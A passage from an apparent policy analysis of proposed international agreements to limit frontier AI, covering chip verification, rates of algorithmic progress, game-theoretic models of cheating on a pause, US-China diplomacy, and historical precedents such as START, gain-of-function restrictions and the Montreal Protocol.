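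Scher and Thiergart argue that greater access can often substitute for missing technology. Inspectors who can enter a data centre, count its chips and watch them on camera need less sophisticated equipment than those who have to stay outside. Five years of serious effort starting now would end in late 2031, about two years after the deal in Plan A. An agreement before late 2031 would have to rely heavily on people in data centres, and on keeping chips switched off wherever inspectors couldn't tell what the chips were doing.

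## How long would control of chips last as training gets cheaper?

A limit on chips restricts how much computation people can do, but the danger comes from what their AI can do. Developers need less computation for a given ability every year, mainly because of better training methods and better data, loosely called algorithmic progress. Phones and laptops are also getting faster, and engineers are learning to train a single model on chips spread over many sites, where inspectors are less likely to notice them.

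If the computation needed falls by a factor of *g* each year, it takes ln *k* / ln *g* years to fall by a factor of *k*. If it falls threefold each year, a run of 10^24 FLOP could match today's run of 10^26 FLOP after about 4.2 years.

| Yearly fall | Years to fall 100-fold | Years to fall 1,000-fold | Years to fall 10,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 6.6 | 10 | 13.3 |
| Threefold | 4.2 | 6.3 | 8.4 |
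| Tenfold | 2 | 3 | 4 |

If the compute needed for training fell a hundredfold, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could do in three weeks a run that now takes 100,000 H100s the same time. That might still not be enough for AGI, because nobody knows how large a run AGI requires. If it would take 10^28 FLOP with today's methods, a cheater who could manage only 10^24 would have to wait for the requirement to fall 10,000-fold. But if it fell threefold each year, it would fall about 177,000-fold over the eleven years of Plan A.

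### How fast is training getting cheaper?

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of algorithmic progress, all close to threefold a year. Epoch AI found that the computation needed halved about every eight months, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in 2025 that the rate was fourfold a year, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated threefold. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because *The Price of Progress* concerns the cost of running models, not training them. It measures how fast the price of getting a given result from open-weight models fell, then adjusts for the fall in hardware prices.

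Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* surveys estimates of how fast the computation needed for training falls, which run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The rate is hard to measure because companies rarely publish how much computation they used, and tests soon become too easy to compare models over many years. The survey's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% range of twofold to fiftyfold, though that guess might change from day to day. On that range, the hundredfold fall could take from about 14 months to more than six years.

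Followers may gain even faster. A LessWrong post, *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, looks at how quickly the computation needed to match an ability falls once somebody else has reached it, which is often the position a covert project would be in. One shortcut is distillation, or training a small model to imitate a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the training computation. But distillation needs a stronger model to copy. Under the MIRI draft nobody would be training one, so a covert project would eventually run out of stronger models to copy, whereas under Plan A it would have better ones each year.

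OpenAI's records suggest that its models' pretraining loss began falling faster in 2026. This loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. Pachocki (2026) published the records in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, and Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed them for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. OpenAI tested 13 models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of its own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

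This doesn't mean that training is getting cheaper seven times as fast, because loss also falls when a company trains a larger model, and a graph of loss against time can't separate the two causes. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests that the curve is steep because OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research and unused computing power at once. If so, the curve should flatten once OpenAI has caught up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, finds little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, which fits this explanation. Mowshowitz also mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the graph is a measurement artefact, but doubts it.

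Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader measures of ability show no such break. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. The acceleration is a reason to plan for a rate faster than threefold, but it doesn't give us a new number for the table.

### Which gains would a limit on chips slow?

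Some improvements pay off mainly in large training runs, so they would be worth less under a cap. Gundlach and colleagues, whose experiments Epoch AI describes, compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The modern version needed 6.3 times less computation for the same result at 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If that trend continued to 10^23 FLOP, the gain would be more than 20,000-fold. Most of this gain comes from two changes, the transformer itself and a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so the 20,000-fold figure depends on a very long extrapolation.

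*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson 2026) uses invented numbers to show how a freeze on computation would slow progress. Suppose a company trains a model on 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026, and its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 to match it. The new methods are about 3.3 times as efficient at that scale. If the company tries the new methods on only 10^25 FLOP, the old ones might match the result with 2.5 × 10^25, making the new methods only 2.5 times as efficient. Davidson thinks the difference is small in practice, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, before training runs have grown much. The MIRI draft would go further than a freeze by capping training runs at 10^24 FLOP, so developers would lose more of the gains.

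*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) measured progress in very small runs, using up to 10^19 FLOP. Patel and Han trained models on combinations of the public methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, and tested them on fairly easy questions. Better data cut the computation needed 12-fold, and better methods cut it 3.7-fold. These gains were mostly independent, so together they make about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Patel and Han warn that careful data selection may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from almost everything. A covert project with few chips would still benefit, and it could download the data.

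The discussion of Plan A raised the hope that tight limits on chips alone could gain 15 to 30 years. If cheats start with a thousandth of the computation needed for a dangerous training run, the limits will last 15 years only if the computation needed falls by less than 1.6-fold a year, and 30 years only if it falls by less than 1.3-fold a year. Patel and Han found faster falls than these even at a tiny scale, so scarce chips would have to slow research a great deal for the limits to last that long.

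Chip controls might not slow the search for ideas much. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Researchers need far more computing power to find out which ideas still work at full scale, because many that look good in small experiments fail in large ones.

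AI can already do some of the small experiments alone. In Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, 18 AI models tried, without human help, to train a small language model more efficiently. The best, Anthropic's Fable 5, closed 81.7% of the gap to the human record in about nine days.

### Training on scattered chips and phones

Decentralised training is difficult because chips usually share their results after every step. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes, which would take 4.4 hours to send over a connection of one gigabit a second. If distant sites exchanged the whole model after each of 100,000 steps, the transfers alone would take 50 years. Engineers therefore let each site take many steps on its own copy before the sites combine their changes. With 500 steps between exchanges, the transfers would take 37 days, and compressing the changes would shorten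 this. But the copies diverge between exchanges, which makes the training less efficient.

Plan A puts the largest decentralised training run so far at about 0.1% of frontier scale. Even if decentralised runs never grew, a run of that size could match a present-day frontier run after 6.3 years if the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, or after three years at Epoch AI's tenfold rate.

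Plan A's other estimate, that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, looks about right for now. If there are six billion such devices and each contributes an average of 10^11 FLOP a second, 5% of them would finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 39 days and one of 10^27 FLOP in just over a year. That average allows for slow connections and for the hours when owners are using their devices.

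If the computing needed for training fell threefold each year, the number of devices needed would fall 81-fold in four years. Astral Codex Ten's figure of a 30% yearly fall in the price of computing implies that the same money would also buy about four times as much computing by then. If phones and laptops improved at that rate, one or two million of them would be enough. The company behind a popular app could reach that many with a single update, though owners might notice their devices heating up and their batteries running down. Plan A's claim that nobody could do this in secret is therefore much more likely to hold in the first years of an agreement than in the last.

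### Could governments limit research as well?

Governments could try to limit what training achieves instead of how much computation it uses. Pachocki proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Under this proposal, as described in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), no company would cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough. Such a limit would still work as pretraining algorithms improved, because it would apply to any model that reached a given loss, however little computation its training used.

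But loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage that follows pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Companies held at a limit would have a reason to do more reinforcement learning, and could use the wait to find better ways to train. A covert project also would not report its loss.

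The MIRI draft would instead ban research likely to advance frontier AI and work that could undermine inspections, which might include research on decentralised training. Scher, who also worked on the draft, lists 28 ways to check or support compliance but does not settle exactly which research should be illegal.

Scher relies most on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to find covert projects. Informants could receive rewards, as well as asylum for their families. An American programme for reporting financial fraud, which pays informants 10–30% of the penalties collected, has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Investigators could also search premises under international warrants, or run sting operations that offer researchers illegal work.

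Companies with the people and equipment to do banned research would have to declare themselves. AI could screen their code and report only suspected violations, which would protect trade secrets, but inspectors would have to confirm that every relevant file was screened. Auditors could work permanently inside the companies, as American nuclear inspectors have done at power plants since 1978. On monitored chips, inspectors could also check that training used no unfamiliar methods. A covert team might invent a new method on a few hidden chips, but it couldn't use that method in a large monitored data centre without revealing it.

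Secret data centres are the largest gap. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of about eight H100s. Once AI can do AI research by itself, a covert project will need only chips and a copy of a capable model, not human experts who might reveal it. Inspectors could try to allow only models that are bad at AI research, but nobody can yet establish an upper limit on what a model can do.

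Even an imperfect ban might gain a lot of time. Scher informally guesses that making the research illegal would cut effort to 1–10% of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, a hundredfold fall would take 42 years instead of 4.2 at 10% of the effort. But research often has diminishing returns, so a tenth of the effort may produce more than a tenth of the progress. If progress were proportional to the square root of effort, the same fall would take about 13 years. AIs that do research could reduce the gain further by replacing the people who left.

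Enforcing the ban would greatly restrict free inquiry. Researchers in fields close to the banned ones might have to register their plans in advance, submit papers for review before publication and work in secure rooms on monitored computers. Scher warns that governments could use such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and that even well-meaning officials might do unintended harm. A government worried about abuse could start with whistleblower channels, which carry little of this risk, but it would learn much less about what declared laboratories were doing.

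### Should AI research be secret or open?

Plan A would do nearly the opposite by making companies publish their research. In the discussion of the plan's announcement, one critic expected that someone would then probably discover and publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. The critic pointed out that Google published the transformer, on which OpenAI and Anthropic later built their success. Under the critic's alternative, only researchers with security clearance could learn advanced methods, and spreading them would be a serious crime. American and Chinese officials would be stationed permanently in each other's laboratories, so that neither government mistook the secrecy for an attempt to get ahead. The long-standing restrictions on radar and nuclear research suggest that governments can enforce such rules.

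One of the plan's authors replied that restricting what researchers say would probably make it harder for the public to assess AI's risks. Another participant asked what would happen if the two governments kept a very efficient method to themselves, since each could then run many superintelligences without the other knowing. The critic agreed that this would still almost certainly end in disaster, and said the main purpose of secrecy was to delay the discovery.

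Supporters of open science object to leaving the frontier to private laboratories. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes a project that publishes its code, experiments and training logs as it goes. Open Athena argues that academics can't contribute to the science of AI unless they can inspect and alter the models. The model uses 23 billion of its parameters at a time and trains on 18 trillion tokens, which takes about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. This is more than twice the MIRI draft's cap, so the draft would forbid the run unless the treaty's technical body made an exception.

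The public needs some kinds of openness more than others. When Pachocki published OpenAI's loss record, competitors learned more about the company's position but not how to catch up. Governments could require companies to publish test results, accidents and safety methods while restricting publication of methods that make training cheaper. Officials would often struggle to decide what to restrict because, as Scher notes, it is hard to predict what research will lead to. Secrets may also leak, since many algorithmic advances are small pieces of knowledge that a researcher can take to another job.

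Publishing efficient methods would do less harm under Plan A than under the MIRI draft. Under Plan A, a covert project would learn the same methods as its rivals, but the rivals would openly apply them to far more chips. Under the MIRI draft's halt, the rivals would not be advancing, so every published improvement would help the covert project overtake them.

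## Would rival governments sign such an agreement and keep it?

A government can halt its own AI companies without anyone else's consent, but foreign companies can then catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that catching up would take about six months if the United States paused alone, and a couple of years if China were the only other country to pause.

A leader that stops might stay ahead for somewhat longer than its lead suggests. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries, one six months behind the other. In this model, the follower takes about 12 months to overtake a leader that stops.

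### How a follower catches up

In Gan's model, the follower does its own research at a speed *a* and also learns from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes a fixed share *δ* of the remaining gap *G* each month, so the follower's total speed is *a* + *δG*. Once the leader stops, the follower has less to copy each month and slows down until it has only its own research. If *a* stays constant, the follower catches up after (1/*δ*) × ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) months, where *G* is the gap when the leader stopped.

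Suppose that diffusion supplies four fifths of the follower's progress at the moment the leader stops. By the time the follower has closed half the gap, it has slowed to 60% of its initial speed, and catching up takes about twice as long as the original lead. Gan took this doubling from the AI Futures Project's estimates of a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time, and worked backwards to find that diffusion must supply about 81% of the follower's initial progress.

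The leader could spend its 12 months on safety research. In Gan's scenario, which starts from the AI Futures Project's pessimistic figures, doing so lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 29%. But that assumes the danger from both countries ends as soon as one of them has AI better than the best human scientists. If the follower's project remains dangerous after that, the chance falls only from 99% to 94%.

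Some kinds of one-sided caution backfire. Ignoring the follower, a monthly cap on risk reduces the chance that the leader's own AI causes a catastrophe from 75% to 65%. But when the follower races, the cap raises the chance that either country causes a catastrophe from 80% to 97%. The cap slows the leader most at the late stage, when AI is most dangerous, which lets the follower catch up.

### Why a joint pause gets harder to keep

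If both countries stop improving their AI, neither falls behind the other. A joint pause of 24 months lowers the chance of catastrophe to 7%, again assuming that the first arrival ends the danger. But each country could gain by secretly continuing to improve its AI.

The temptation to cheat grows during a pause because chips keep accumulating. Gan assumes that each country's computing power doubles every six months, and that four times the computing power doubles the speed of research. A secret project that starts a year into the pause therefore does its own research twice as fast as one that starts on the first day. The cheater needs 12 months to catch up with the leader if it starts on the first day, 8.6 months if it starts after one year, and 5.74 months if it starts after two, although the visible gap between the countries hasn't changed. This catch-up time determines how long the leader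 has to discover the cheating and restart its own programme.

Gan then asks whether governments would accept enough inspection to deter cheating. Gan assumes that each government values survival at 1 and sole control of advanced AI at another 4. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a government's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

| This government | Its rival | Chance of catastrophe | Share of control | Payoff |
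|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 10% | Half | 2.5 |
| Advances | Pauses | 20% | All | 3.2 |
| Advances | Advances | 40% | Half | 1.0 |
| Pauses | Advances | 20% | None | 0.6 |

A joint pause, for example, gives each government a payoff of 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. Without inspection, each government does better by advancing, whether its rival pauses or advances, so they race and get 1.0 each.

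With inspection, a government that cheats might get a payoff of 3.2, but if inspectors find its secret project in time, its rival restarts and the payoff falls to 1.0. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely discovery reaches 32%. A shorter response window requires more monitoring to reach that figure. If inspectors find a secret project at an average rate of *m* per month, their chance of finding it within a window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*), so *m* must be at least 0.383/*w*.

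Each government gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, so an agreement is possible only if the monitoring needed for deterrence costs each of them no more than that. Gan sets this cost at 27*m* for each country.

| Months into the pause | Catch-up time in months | Cost of enough monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 |

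The cost of inspections passes 1.5 at month 18.9, when catch-up time has fallen to 6.89 months. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but both governments would rather race than pay for the inspections.

If both countries also commit to the same safety research, and inspectors verify it, cooperating becomes safer and lasts until month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8. A country that began cheating then could not catch up before the 36-month pause was due to end. Doubling the cost prevents an agreement from starting. Each month that a government needs to restart its programme makes cooperation end about four months sooner. Even with monitoring at half the cost, the agreement would fail well before the end of the five years that Plan A would hold its final ceiling.

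The growth of computing power matters as much as anything in these terms. In Gan's model, if it doubled every three months instead of six, cooperation would end at month 10.9. Davidson has criticised Plan A on similar grounds, for adding "dry tinder", meaning chips that a country could quickly turn to AI research if the deal collapsed. Under the MIRI draft, the council could cap chip production, which would delay or prevent the end of cooperation in Gan's model, though secret work on training methods that need less computing power could still bring it about.

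### How far to trust the dates

The figure of month 18.9 depends on the model's assumptions and is not a forecast. Gan says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, and the cost of monitoring is also a chosen number. The model also assumes that inspectors never raise false alarms. The useful result is the direction of change, which holds for a wide range of values.

The model probably makes cheating too easy by assuming that the follower can secretly run its whole national programme, with all the chips the programme would have had by then. If every new chip were tracked, the follower could cheat only with its hidden stock, and the window would shrink much more slowly.

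The model also treats being behind as a decisive loss. Yet with Gan's numbers, even if the follower passed a leader that waited the full 36 months, the leader would still be the first to build AI better than the best human scientists.

Deterrence is also a fairly weak standard, because a government that cheated despite a 32% chance of discovery would get away with it 68% of the time. Reducing that 68% to 10% at the start of the pause would cost each country about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from cooperating.

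The threat to restart the race must also be believable. The game's payoffs are based on a 40% chance that a race ends in catastrophe, but the scenario in the rest of the paper uses 80%. At 80%, a leader that discovered cheating would rather let the cheat go ahead than join a race that would probably end in disaster, so the threat would not deter cheating. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly. The threat becomes credible after 6.1 months, and cooperation is then possible only until month 10.4. Anyone who thinks that building superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone therefore needs a response to cheating other than racing. The MIRI draft provides one by allowing members to sabotage or bomb the cheat's data centres.

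More evenly matched rivals have less time to respond. A follower with as much computing power as the leader, but six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, so an agreement could start only if monitoring became cheaper. If the countries were equally capable, any secret advance would immediately put the cheating country ahead. An agreement between them is possible only if a cheating country needs a long lead to gain a decisive advantage. If the lead must equal 12 months' progress, cooperation can last until month 12.4. If six months' progress is enough, no agreement can start at the assumed cost.

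China may be a stronger rival than Gan's follower. China has about 14% as much AI computing power as the United States, while the follower's own research is equivalent to what 1.7% of the leader's computing power could produce. When Gan raises the follower's figure to about 7% and 18%, cooperation ends after 8 months and 2.5 months, respectively. Comparing China with Gan's followers is rough because a country's total stock of chips doesn't show how many its best laboratory can use. But the comparison suggests that an agreement with China would need cheaper monitoring than Gan assumes, or tight control of new chips.

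### Would a covert project be worth the risk?

In Plan A's scenario, the covert project has only hidden chips, about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the world has around 200 million at the start of 2029 and uses roughly half of them for AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks such a project has less than a 10% chance of both escaping detection and progressing fast enough to win, and concludes that one wouldn't be worth starting.

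One sceptic asked why the project would need more than ten years for work that an open race would finish in about one. One of the plan's authors pointed to the project's shortage of computing power. As a rough check, Gan's assumption about research speed implies that with a 200th of the computing power, the project would work about 14 times more slowly, so a year's work would take about 14 years.

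A larger project would be more dangerous. The team's median estimate of what China could divert before the deal, ignoring the chance of detection, is 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Diversion on this scale is plausible, given that Epoch AI estimates smugglers had brought 660,000 into China by the end of 2025. By the same check, a project of that size would take about eight years, less than the eleven that Plan A lasts. The low odds therefore depend on finding the larger projects as well as on the smaller ones being slow.

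Even a small chance of winning can tempt a government to cheat if failure carries no penalty. Suppose a covert project has a 10% chance of winning, and the agreement carries on as before if the project fails unnoticed. With Gan's payoffs, the cheat would gain 0.7 by winning and lose 1.5 if discovered. If we ignore the cost of the project, cheating is worthwhile only when the chance of discovery is below about 5%. Inspectors could probably achieve a higher chance than that, even if they missed most small data centres.

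One reader of the AI Futures Project's work objected that slowing America could be a goal in itself for China, which would then benefit from signing and cheating even if its own project never succeeded. But the deal would slow America just as much if China complied, so this goal gives China a reason to sign, and cheating would put the slowdown at risk.

The objection is stronger if China expects the deal to collapse. Another participant pointed out that no country could easily gain a new lead while everyone published their research. If the deal then broke down, dozens of laboratories might be able to build superintelligence. Plan A would therefore make the rivals more alike, and in Gan's model, rivals that are more alike have less time to respond to each other.

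The reader who raised the objection later suggested describing the plan more modestly. America would give up some of its lead to gain several years for alignment research, knowing that China would cheat in small ways and eventually leave the agreement. On this view, an imperfect agreement is worth signing if researchers can achieve enough before it ends.

### What happened with nuclear weapons

The United States and the Soviet Union faced similar questions when they negotiated START, the 1991 treaty that cut their long-range nuclear weapons. Gan notes that a 1989 American assessment separated three tasks: collecting information, judging whether any cheating mattered strategically, and having countermeasures in time. A few hidden missiles would have mattered little to a country with thousands of warheads, so neither side needed perfect inspection. The same reasoning applies better to Plan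 A, which has large open projects, than to the halt in the MIRI draft.

The superpowers took a long time to accept inspectors. Their 1972 agreements relied on satellites to check compliance, and neither country let the other inspect its missile bases until after the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. New START, which took effect in 2011, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. The world now has less than a fifth as many nuclear warheads as in 1986, though the end of the Cold War explains much of the decline.

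These treaties eventually broke down, but undetected cheating wasn't the cause. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of violating the INF Treaty with a new cruise missile, but didn't leave the treaty until 2019. New START inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

North Korea is a more worrying precedent for an agreement that depends on a timely response. It expelled international inspectors in December 2002 and tested its first nuclear bomb in October 2006. Other governments had almost four years to act, far longer than any window in Gan's main example, but never settled on a response that would stop the programme. In Gan's model, a government responds whenever doing so is in its interest. Real governments may disagree with each other about what to do, or hope that the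 problem will go away.

Inspection can also be dangerous for the country that accepts it. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the transparency needed to prove compliance can threaten a state's security. In the 1990s, for example, American intelligence used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. In December 1998, American and British air strikes hit some of those services.

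The problem may be worse for AI than for nuclear weapons. Under START, each country could count the other's missile submarines without learning where they were on patrol, so some missiles would still survive a surprise attack. An agreement on chips would put nearly all of them in buildings whose locations both governments knew. Inspection devices that reveal only hashes would keep the operator's code secret, but they wouldn't protect the building from attack.

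Gan's monitoring cost covers only resources, not this loss of security. At the start of the pause, after subtracting the monitoring cost, each government in the example is 0.64 better off than it would be in a race. If a government thought that exposing its data centres would do it more harm than that, it would refuse to sign. But AI is in some ways easier to negotiate over than many other subjects, because only two countries have to agree at first and both have a great deal to lose.

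### Where Washington and Beijing stand

Even the designers of Plan A think governments will probably not adopt it. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about the plan, report that the designers give it or something like it a 5–20% chance. Timewell reports their estimate as 3–15%, and says they consider an all-out race most likely, at 25–50%.

The U.S. and Chinese governments have begun to discuss the risks of AI. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Talks resumed under Trump. In September, Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that officials had just held talks on AI.

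Trump and Xi then met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups. The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the dialogue to include exchanging methods for testing advanced models (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

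At their next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, the two leaders agreed that people should always take part in major military decisions involving AI. Bessent called this one of the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement would be very hard to verify, and it doesn't limit how capable AI becomes. None of the agreements from the two summits covers the number of chips either country has or the size of its training runs.

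The leaders also differed in public about how much to regulate. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to address security risks together. In September, Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, his administration tightened its controls on chips that Chinese companies rent overseas. Bessent argued that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay ahead.

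In Gan's model, these attitudes matter so much because most of the gain from cooperating comes from avoiding a dangerous race. A government that thought racing was no more dangerous than pausing, with a 10% risk either way, would gain only the 0.6 it saved in development costs. Cheating would also look more attractive to it, and an agreement would then need a response window of about four years instead of 6.89 months.

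The incident channel could make a later agreement easier to keep if it helped governments respond faster. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements leave out who would staff it and what would happen after an alert. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, with tariff cuts and the future of a trade truce among the issues still unresolved.

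## Can evidence, public opinion and domestic law bring about a halt?

Governments that won't limit AI today might do so if they saw convincing evidence of danger. Critch expected demonstrations of new AI abilities to persuade them, but Wentworth and Yudkowsky doubted it because the world had not banned gain-of-function research on viruses. In a later discussion, one participant asked for a theory that explained why governments funded this research and still predicted that they would respond helpfully to AGI. Events since 2022 have complicated the comparison.

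### What happened to gain-of-function research?

In 2012, two groups of scientists reported that they had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. A year-long moratorium on H5N1 research followed, according to The Scientist's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*. In October 2014, the US government stopped funding experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. The funding stop came after federal laboratories had mishandled anthrax and bird flu, according to Steenhuysen's (2017) *U.S. lifts funding ban on studies that enhance dangerous germs*.

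The pause lasted three years. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) replaced it with a review by the health department before each grant. (NIH, the National Institutes of Health, is the main American funder of medical research.) ASPR's *Research Reviews*, the department's own record, lists only four projects that reached the reviewers up to 2024. The reviewers accepted two with changes and refused to fund the risky parts of the other two.

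By then COVID-19 had killed millions of people, and some officials suspected that the virus had leaked from a laboratory in Wuhan. The Biden administration announced tighter rules in May 2024, though they were narrower than an earlier proposal, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). On 5 May 2025, the day before the rules were due to take effect, Trump signed an order that cut off federal funding for such research until a stricter policy was ready, and implied that the research could have started the pandemic, as Axios' *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research* (2025) reported. NIH suspended dozens of grants. ASM (2025), a society of microbiologists, protested on behalf of 40 organisations that this made the country more vulnerable to disease.

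The White House missed its own deadline for the new policy, which appeared in July 2026. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research". The term covers work that could have serious consequences for society and is likely to make a biological agent more harmful, more transmissible or harder to treat, among other effects. Scientists who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. Borderline projects can go ahead if an independent body finds that they fall outside the definition. Researchers may still design dangerous organisms on a computer, unless the work involves countries or institutions that the government distrusts.

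Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who favours stricter controls, thinks the new U.S. policy on risky pathogen research could turn out anywhere from too permissive to too restrictive, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The policy doesn't cover privately funded work at institutions that take no federal money. According to a footnote, stopping all such research in the United States would require a new statute.

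### How far does the comparison hold?

Since the American prohibition, Wentworth and Yudkowsky can no longer say governments have done nothing. But it came twelve years after the first pause and six years after the start of a pandemic, and it binds only one country. AGI might require a much faster response.

It also relies on control over funding, which governments hardly have for AI. Governments pay for much of the world's virus research, so they can stop a lot of it by withholding grants. But private companies pay for frontier AI, so a ban on federal funding would barely affect them. To stop them, Congress would have to pass the kind of law that it still hasn't passed for viruses.

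On the other hand, AI matters more to governments than viruses do. The US government has imposed costly and disruptive export controls on chips, and has done nothing comparable about viruses. Some participants in the later discussion thought this alone put AI in a different category, though they accepted that governments that take AI seriously may still respond badly.

One case is also weak evidence. Suppose someone who doesn't know how often governments ban dangerous technologies treats every frequency from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After seeing *n* such technologies go unbanned and none banned, they should put the chance of a ban next time at 1/(*n* + 2). One failure lowers that chance from 50% to 33%. It would take 98 failures to reach the 1% that Wentworth's "multiple orders of magnitude" requires. Wentworth regards viruses as the easier case, so a failure there should count for more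 than an ordinary failure, but hardly for as much as 98 of them.

People have also succeeded in slowing valuable technologies for reasons of safety or ethics, and Grace (2022) lists examples in *Let's think about slowing down AI*. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium kills 500,000 people a year. Hardly anyone pursues human cloning or the genetic modification of babies, even though countries have no explicit agreement against them and might gain a competitive advantage from them. Grace concludes that economic forces are weaker than people tend to think.

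Grace was looking for examples of restraint, so we can't tell from the list how common restraint is. Most of the examples are also delays, and a delay is pivotal only if somebody uses it well. The restraint on modifying babies was, moreover, broken by a scientist in China, who edited the genes of embryos that were later born and went to prison for it. That restraint survived because the violation did limited damage, but a single violation of a halt on superintelligence might kill everyone.

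### Why the Montreal Protocol worked

The best precedent for a worldwide halt is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would break down the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later, before anyone had firmly established that CFCs caused the hole, 24 countries and the European Community agreed to halve their use. Later amendments required a complete phase-out, by 1996 in rich countries. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and the world has phased out about 99% of the chemicals covered.

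Evidence started the process of phasing out CFCs, but the incentives were unusually good. DuPont, the largest producer, expected to make money from substitutes. Treaty members stopped trading CFCs with non-members, so a country that stayed out lost both suppliers and customers. Poorer countries had ten extra years to comply and a fund to help with the cost.

The United States would also have gained by cutting its CFCs alone. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), reproduces estimates that doing so would bring the country about $1.4 trillion in benefits at a cost of $21 billion. But a country that halts AI development alone may gain only the months its rivals need to catch up.

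An agreement on AI could copy some of these features. The MIRI draft's ban on selling chips to outsiders resembles the protocol's trade rules, and might be more effective because few companies make advanced chips. Existing models and specialised AI could replace AGI for many commercial purposes, much as new refrigerants replaced CFCs. But they would not satisfy a government that wanted AGI to dominate its rivals.

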